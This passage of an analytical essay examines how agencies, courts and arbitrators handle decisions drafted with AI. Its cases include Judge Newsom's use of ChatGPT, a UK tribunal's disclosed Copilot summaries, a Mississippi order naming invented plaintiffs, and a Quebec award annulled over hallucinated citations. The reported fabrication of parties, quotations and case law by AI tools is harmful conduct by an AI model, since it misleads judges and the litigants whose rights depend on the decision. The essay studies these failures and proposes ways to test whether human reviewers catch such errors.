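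The reviewer also needs the file. If she sees only the draft, she can check its grammar and logic but can't discover the neighbour's note or a tenancy agreement that the model overlooked. The Dutch officials who reviewed flagged childcare claims had the power to disagree, but they didn't know why the system had flagged the families. Links to the exact passages in the file help her check what the draft mentions. To find what it leaves out, she has to look through at least part of the file without relying on the draft. In contested cases she should note her own provisional view before opening the draft, so she can compare the two. That takes longer, which is another reason to concentrate on refusals.

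The reviewer must be able to depart from the AI's draft in practice as well as formally. If accepting a draft takes one click and rejecting it means writing two pages and explaining herself to a manager, the agency has shown that it prefers acceptance. It could ask for a short reason in both cases, naming the document that persuaded her, and count a rejected draft as finished work. The bail studies suggest that wide discretion isn't enough without feedback, because most judges overrode the algorithm badly and presumably never found out. Reviewers need to learn later which of their changes were right.

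An agency can't know whether any of this works without measuring it. The disagreement rate, meaning the share of drafts that reviewers change, is easy to collect and worth publishing. A rate near zero, as in the 92 Los Angeles requests, should prompt an investigation. But a higher rate doesn't prove the review is good. In the example with 10,000 cases, the reviewer changes 3.4% of the decisions, which seems reasonable, but more than half of her changes are mistakes.

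The agency could estimate *d* by slipping 200 drafts with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and stopping those drafts before they reach any claimant. If reviewers catch 60, *d* is about 30%, give or take six points. The agency could estimate *f* by having a second official, who hasn't seen the first one's decision, recheck a sample of correct drafts. The planted errors should include wrong dates as well as missing evidence and misleading reasons, which are the hardest to notice in a fluent draft.

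If the measurements show that officials can't catch such errors in the time they have, the agency shouldn't describe their signatures as human decisions. It should treat the decisions as automated, which means finding a law that permits them, telling claimants that no official has studied their cases so they can object, and offering a proper review to those who do.

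## How courts and tribunals treat decisions written with AI

If the housing claimant could prove that a machine wrote her letter, a tribunal would have to rule on whether that alone makes the decision invalid. Courts in several countries have ruled on judgments, arbitration awards and official letters written partly by software, and have accepted some and rejected others.

Courts and tribunals draw on three ideas to explain how they treat decisions written with AI. *Authorship* requires that the person appointed to decide actually decided. *Accuracy* requires that the decision rests on real facts and real law. *Accountability* requires that an identifiable person or institution has adopted the decision and can defend it. A careful judge satisfies all three, so most cases don't show which one matters. An official who releases a correct letter unread satisfies accuracy but not authorship, and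 she satisfies accountability only in the limited sense that her name is on the letter.

### Asking a model what a word means

James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, built a trampoline into the ground at a client's home, and his insurer refused to defend him after a child was injured on it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the insurer because Snell had said in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment. The case had seemed to depend on whether "landscaping", which his policy covered, included the trampoline.

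Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately to describe an experiment. He had asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether installing an in-ground trampoline qualified. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered that it could. Newsom suggested that judges might consult language models alongside dictionaries, because the models are trained on an enormous amount of everyday writing. He also warned that models can produce false information, that they miss speech that never reaches the internet, and that litigants might try to influence the text used to train them. He thought judges should disclose their prompts and try several models, and he rejected asking a model for a meaning and mechanically applying it.

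He followed his own advice a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*, the robbery case about the phrase "physically restrained". He asked three models ten times each what the phrase meant. The thirty answers differed in wording and length but had a central idea in common.

This is probably the easiest to defend of all the uses that have come before a court. Judges who look up a word have always relied on someone else's definition, so authorship is hardly an issue, and because the prompt was disclosed, the losing side can argue that it was slanted. Accuracy is harder to establish. Thirty answers may be similar because English speakers agree, or only because three companies trained their models on much the same text. A party who wants to repeat the experiment two years later may find that the developer has withdrawn the model. The answers Newsom obtained did not decide the outcome in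 *Snell*, where the model's answer would have helped the side that lost.

### A judge who disclosed his summaries

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's First-tier Tribunal ruled on an application for the disclosure of documents in a tax dispute. He stated in the decision that he had used AI to produce it. He used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges in England and Wales can use on their own secure system, to summarise documents. He treated the summaries as first drafts and checked that they were accurate. He did not use the tool for legal research.

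McNall also explained that he thought the case suitable because it concerned a point of case management, both sides had put their whole argument in writing, and he did not have to assess any witness's credibility. He applied the test of whether a fair reading of the decision shows that the judge brought independent judgment to the issues. He concluded that it did, and accepted responsibility for everything in the decision.

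Nobody had required him to disclose this. Under the guidance for judges in England and Wales, a judge generally has no duty to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The guidance describes AI as potentially useful for summarising but recommends against using it for legal analysis.

McNall's disclosure helped the parties more than his test could. A fluent decision reads as though someone exercised independent judgment whether or not anyone did, which was also the problem with the claimant's three paragraphs. McNall told the parties which tool he had used, what he had used it for and what he had checked, so a party who suspected that a summary had left out a key document knew where to look. A first-tier tribunal's decision doesn't bind other judges, but this one is a good model of how to disclose the use of AI.

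### The Colombian judge and ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court dealt with a more troubling use in ruling T-323 of 2024, which concerned the judge who had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's healthcare. The child's family wanted an exemption from the fees his insurer charged for therapy. The judge upheld an earlier ruling for the family and copied into his judgment four questions he had put to ChatGPT, with the answers. He had asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether demanding them is a barrier to healthcare, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. The fourth question, whether courts should grant such claims, was the one he had to decide himself.

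The Constitutional Court asked whether the judge had let ChatGPT take his place, which would have denied the family and the insurer a decision from a judge and violated their right to due process. The Court found that he had not, because his judgment already contained enough legal grounds to support the result and he had used ChatGPT only after reaching it. It still criticised him for explaining too little about the tool and why he needed it. It set out principles for future use, including transparency, responsibility, privacy, verification and human control. It also ordered the judiciary's governing body to issue guidelines, which it did in December 2024.

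The outcome seems right, but the Court's reason for it is odd. The order of paragraphs in a judgment does not show the order in which the judge thought of the grounds, and a judge who wanted to hide reliance on a model could put their own paragraphs first. The Court's approach is also most lenient when AI contributes nothing to the decision. A judge who consults a model early, learns of a missed precedent and changes their mind has used it more sensibly than one who asks for support after deciding.

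This judgment stood because it was still adequate without the ChatGPT passages. A tribunal could apply the same test to the housing letter. If an official had written her own note explaining why the man was a partner and not a lodger, the machine's three paragraphs would hardly matter. Without such a note, deleting them would leave no reasons for the decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Loomis*, upholding the sentence because the judge had grounds other than the secret score.

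### Invented plaintiffs in Mississippi

A Mississippi law of 2025, House Bill 1193, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students and others sued, and on 20 July 2025 US District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order against the law. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. The order also attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory", and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

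The state pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate's court removed the order from the public docket, substituted a corrected version backdated to 20 July, and refused to restore the original. Wingate defended this as correcting "clerical mistakes", which federal rules allow, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. In October 2025 he wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" and that the draft had reached the docket without his chambers' usual review. The corrected version still cited a nonexistent Fourth Circuit case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*.

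On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated Wingate's injunction against the law and ordered the chief judge to reassign the case. The majority found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, which is an ordinary reason to vacate an injunction. It also criticised the fabrications, but it did not strike down the decision for being written with AI. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) reports that the panel overturned an injunction from August 2025, which came after the restraining order with the invented plaintiffs.

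The fabrications bear most directly on the reassignment. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the panel applied both of its circuit's tests for removing a judge and found that the case met each. Under the stricter test, the panel considers whether the judge would struggle to set aside his mistaken views, whether a new judge is needed to preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste too much work. Under the looser test, it considers whether an objective observer might reasonably question his impartiality. Neither test depends on what software he used, so the result would have been the same if a clerk had invented the plaintiffs unaided and the judge had then hidden the order.

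The panel's decision therefore rested on the factual and legal errors and on how Judge Wingate handled them. AI appears in the opinion mainly in Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, but only one colleague joined his full opinion. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case. The panel imposed no sanction and did not rule on whether the challenged law is constitutional. In late October the plaintiffs still had several weeks to ask for a rehearing.

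Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that a judge at the hearing asked whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision. It would be very hard to be confident of that. A court reviewing an ordinary mistake can ask whether the remaining authorities support the result, as the Colombian court did. But when invented material runs through an order, a reader can't tell which of the remaining statements a person ever considered.

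Other courts have had similar failures. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion with fake quotations on the same day that Wingate withdrew his order, as the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed a divorce order that the husband's lawyer had prepared, probably with AI, and that cited two fictitious cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The trial judge may never have used an AI tool, but trusted a draft prepared by the winning side, as American trial judges often do.

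### What the rules permit

Courts and legislators have started to set limits in advance. Guidelines that Quebec's courts issued in 2026 are among the strictest. Judges there may use AI to edit text, but not to do legal reasoning, assess evidence or draft reasons.

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves for the judge every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what order to make. The Ministry of Justice regulates the AI tools that courts use to organise their work and simplify judicial tasks. The article has no separate rule on drafting, so a judge who decides a case and asks a model to write up her grounds may be complying with it, at least if the ministry has authorised the tool.

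Brazil's National Council of Justice is more permissive. Its Resolution 615 of 2025 classes using AI to draft text for judicial acts as low-risk, provided the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. It classes tools that weigh evidence, or that draw conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, as high-risk. Courts may use those tools too, but only with audits and continuous monitoring, and a judge must still make the decision.

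| Use of AI | Quebec courts' guidelines (2026) | Italy's Law 132 (2025) | Brazil's Resolution 615 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the judge's text | Allowed | No specific rule | Allowed |
| Drafting reasons | Forbidden | No specific rule, but the judge must make the decision | Allowed under the judge's instructions and supervision |
| Assessing evidence | Forbidden | Reserved for the judge | High-risk, with extra controls; the judge decides |
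| Applying the law to the facts | Forbidden | Reserved for the judge | High-risk, with extra controls; the judge decides |

The regimes all require a judge to make the decision, but they differ on whether the judge must also write the reasons. Quebec's ban on AI-written drafts covers even a flawless draft that the judge would have checked line by line, so concern for accuracy can't fully explain it. The ban makes more sense as a way to preserve the discipline that judges get from writing their own reasons.

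Editing is hard to separate from drafting. A judge might type "claim fails, no proof of tenancy" and ask a model to turn it into formal prose. If the model returns a paragraph on the burden of proof, it has added a reason, though the judge asked only for better wording. A Quebec judge would need to compare the two versions to know whether she had broken the rule.

Brazil's approach is easier to follow, but the parties may learn less. A judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision can choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically log the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The log is a good idea, but it would be more useful if the losing party could see the entry for her case.

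Canadian institutions had begun to write rules well before the Quebec guidelines. The Federal Court of Canada announced in 2023 that it would not use AI to make its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. Escott (2025), in *Duty to give AI reasons*, reads the country's court guidelines together and argues that whoever adopts an AI system's analysis must be able to explain and justify it. This requirement is demanding but possible if it means that a judge must explain why the analysis is right from the law and the evidence, without reference to the model. Read that way, it would have stopped Wingate's order, which included invented plaintiffs. A judge could not meet the requirement if she had to describe what went on inside the model, and the model may not describe that faithfully either.

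### A letter that nobody decided to send

An Australian court had to consider whether anyone had made a decision at all. The courts and tribunals in all these other cases assumed that somebody had, and considered whether the decision was a good one.

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest. An official typed details of his case into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template and issued it before the official had read it. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which included the interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

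Pintarich argued that the tax office had decided to waive the remaining interest and was bound by its decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court rejected this argument by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about waiving the interest, so there was no decision to be bound by. The High Court of Australia declined to hear an appeal.

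Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to reflect how governments now work, because automated systems increasingly produce official outcomes without any person forming a view on the individual case. He warned that the majority's approach would undermine basic principles of administrative law, because a citizen could rely on a clear letter from the authority with power to decide, then learn that it had no legal effect because an official had not gone through the required mental process.

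The majority's reasoning could help or harm the housing claimant. If no official considered whether she had a partner, she could argue that the agency never decided to stop her benefit and must keep paying it. But if the same system had written to confirm her benefit, the agency could later say that nobody had decided that either. The agency also holds most of the evidence about what its staff were thinking, so it can choose when to raise the point. The mental-process test was meant to ensure that a person decides, but in *Pintarich* it meant that the institution was not bound by its own letter.

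Legislators can avoid this result by attributing the machine's output to someone. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each one as the head's own. Under such a provision, a letter like the claimant's is a decision that she can appeal against and the department can't disown. The head is answerable for the decision even though the head didn't consider her case or write the decision.

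### Arbitration and the arbitrator the parties chose

Arbitration raises the same questions, but an arbitrator's power to decide comes from the parties' agreement rather than from the state. If the parties can agree to an award without reasons, they can perhaps also agree to an award made by a machine, though it may be difficult to work out what they agreed to.

In August 2025 an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, ruled for a public health authority in its dispute with the operator of a care residence in Montreal. When the losing side looked up his citations, three led to unrelated judgments, and these were the only authorities he had used for his own reasoning, according to Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator*. The others appeared in his summary of the parties' positions. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* in April 2026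 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

The legal route to this result matters more than the false citations. Parties who choose binding arbitration generally give up the right to appeal, so a court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Sheehan therefore needed a fault in the procedure. He found that by relying on sources the AI tool had invented, the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power", in the words that Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, quote. The argument has roughly this form:

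1. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide.
2. The person who decides must be the one who heard the case.
3. This arbitrator did not verify the legal reasoning that an AI tool generated for him.
4. So the tool made part of the decision, and the parties had no hearing before whoever made it.

In *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*, Sookman (2026) traces the second step to the maxim "he who decides must hear", part of the ordinary right to a fair hearing. The court objected to AI going beyond its role as a tool and in effect deciding the case and writing the reasons, but it did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

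The last step is the weak one. Jeanniot might have reached his own view of the contract and then asked a tool for cases to support it. That would have been careless, and probably insincere, but he would still have made the decision himself. The court had no direct evidence of his thinking, so it inferred from his plain failure to check the reasoning that he had handed it over. The inference is fair as a presumption, since the arbitrator knows what he did and the parties have no means of finding out. But it relies on the false citations as proof of delegation, and a model that cited three real cases would have left no such proof.

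The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of dispute resolution, has gone the other way and offers an AI arbitrator openly. It launched the service in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone, and planned to extend it to other kinds of case. It works in this order:

1. Both parties agree to use it and submit their claims and evidence.
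2. The system summarises each side's case, and each side can correct the summary.
3. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award with reasons.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

Letting the parties correct the summary is an improvement on many human procedures. The housing claimant could have added that the man was her lodger before her case was decided. The system would then have received her explanation, though the chance to correct the summary doesn't show that a correction will affect the result.

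The human's role is more doubtful. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) calls it secondary, quoting the AAA's chief technology officer, who described the concept as "let the AI lead", with a person to "review and validate the AI's output". Mayer Brown summarises the Quebec ruling in nearly opposite terms, saying that AI may assist decision-making but must not drive it. An arbitrator who let the AI lead in an ordinary Quebec case might well have the award set aside.

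Consent can reconcile the two. Jeanniot's parties had chosen a human arbitrator but got a decision made partly by a machine. Parties who use the AAA's service agree to have a machine lead and a person check its work, so they get the decision-maker they chose. Their consent covers only the procedure the AAA describes, in which a person reviews the award, and would not cover a signature on an unread draft. Some countries also restrict who can arbitrate. French law, for instance, requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person, so a human would have to sign the award.

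Consent to arbitration is weakest when one side wrote the contract. In April 2025 John LaPaglia, a customer of the video game company Valve, asked a federal court in San Diego to vacate an American Arbitration Association award against him. His petition in *LaPaglia v. Valve* alleges that the human arbitrator had ChatGPT write the decision. The evidence is circumstantial. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for another piece of writing and wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos, and the award came quickly and contained facts that nobody had put in evidence. LaPaglia's lawyers also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked machine-written, but its answer is almost worthless as proof because models can't reliably identify machine-written text.

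LaPaglia's legal argument resembles the one that succeeded in Quebec. The argument is that the contract provided for a decision by a neutral person, so an arbitrator who hands the work to a machine exceeds his powers, which is one of the few grounds on which American courts can vacate an award. *Move v. Citigroup* (2016) gives this some support. In that case, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind San Diego vacated an award because the panel's chairman had falsely claimed to be a lawyer. The parties had been promised a qualified chairman, and it didn't matter whether his decision was right.

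LaPaglia had apparently not succeeded by May 2026, since Mayer Brown still described the Quebec annulment as the first of its kind. Such claims are hard to win with evidence like his. The Quebec applicant could prove its case by searching a database for three citations, while LaPaglia has to prove what the arbitrator did in private. If a court accepted that the arbitrator had delegated the decision, LaPaglia's case for annulment would be stronger than that of a company that had opted into the AAA's service. A consumer who clicks through a game store's terms has agreed to arbitration largely in name, and has not agreed to let a machine decide the case.

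### Authorship, accuracy or accountability

Authorship can't mean that the decision-maker must have written the words. McNall used machine-made summaries, Brazil permits machine-made drafts, and judges have for generations signed opinions written by their clerks. Quebec's guidelines come closest to requiring this, but they set out good practice and don't determine which judgments are void. Authorship fits the cases much better if it means forming the judgment oneself. The Colombian court, the Quebec Superior Court and the majority in *Pintarich* all asked whether a person had reached a conclusion. None of them could observe this, so they inferred the answer from the order of the paragraphs, unchecked citations, or an official's admission that he had not read a letter.

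Concern about accuracy explains the results in Mississippi and Georgia, and it clearly first drew attention to the Montreal award, but it doesn't explain why courts treat invented authorities so much more harshly than misread ones. A judge who misunderstands a real case may do the losing party just as much harm, yet an appeal court normally corrects the mistake and sends the case back to the same judge. An invented case also shows that nobody looked it up, so the error is evidence of how the decision was made. In *ARIHQ*, the court had no power to correct errors of law, so the error could matter only as evidence of that process.

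Accountability mostly explains which AI-assisted decisions survived. Those that did had someone who could defend them without relying on the AI. McNall had checked his summaries and accepted responsibility for the result, and the Colombian judge had given adequate grounds of his own. In the decisions that failed, the person whose name was on the document could not defend its contents. Wingate made this worse by withdrawing the original order from public view and calling the inaccuracies clerical, and the remedy was a new judge as well as a corrected order.

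*Pintarich* is the main exception. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process, which let the tax office escape responsibility for a letter it had sent. Kerr's dissent fits the other cases better, as does the social security law that attributes a program's decisions to the head of the department. *Pintarich* shows that a court that treats human authorship as an end in itself can protect the institution that failed to provide it. In *ARIHQ*, requiring a human author protected the party who lost.

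If this reading is right, the housing claimant's best argument is to ask who at the agency considered whether the man was a lodger, which documents that person read, and why those documents were enough, rather than to object that a machine wrote her letter. If an official can answer from the file, the decision will probably stand, whoever drafted it. An official who can only repeat the three paragraphs is in much the same position as Jeanniot, although in her case the address and the electricity bill are real.

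Nearly all the failed decisions came to light because a model invented something that a lawyer could look up. Models that cite only real authorities will leave fewer such errors to find, though the people who sign the decisions may be reading them no more carefully. Courts will then depend on records of what the system drafted and what a person changed. In the Mississippi case, even the text of the first order was nearly lost. The appeal judges, who called themselves "lucky", could read it only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.
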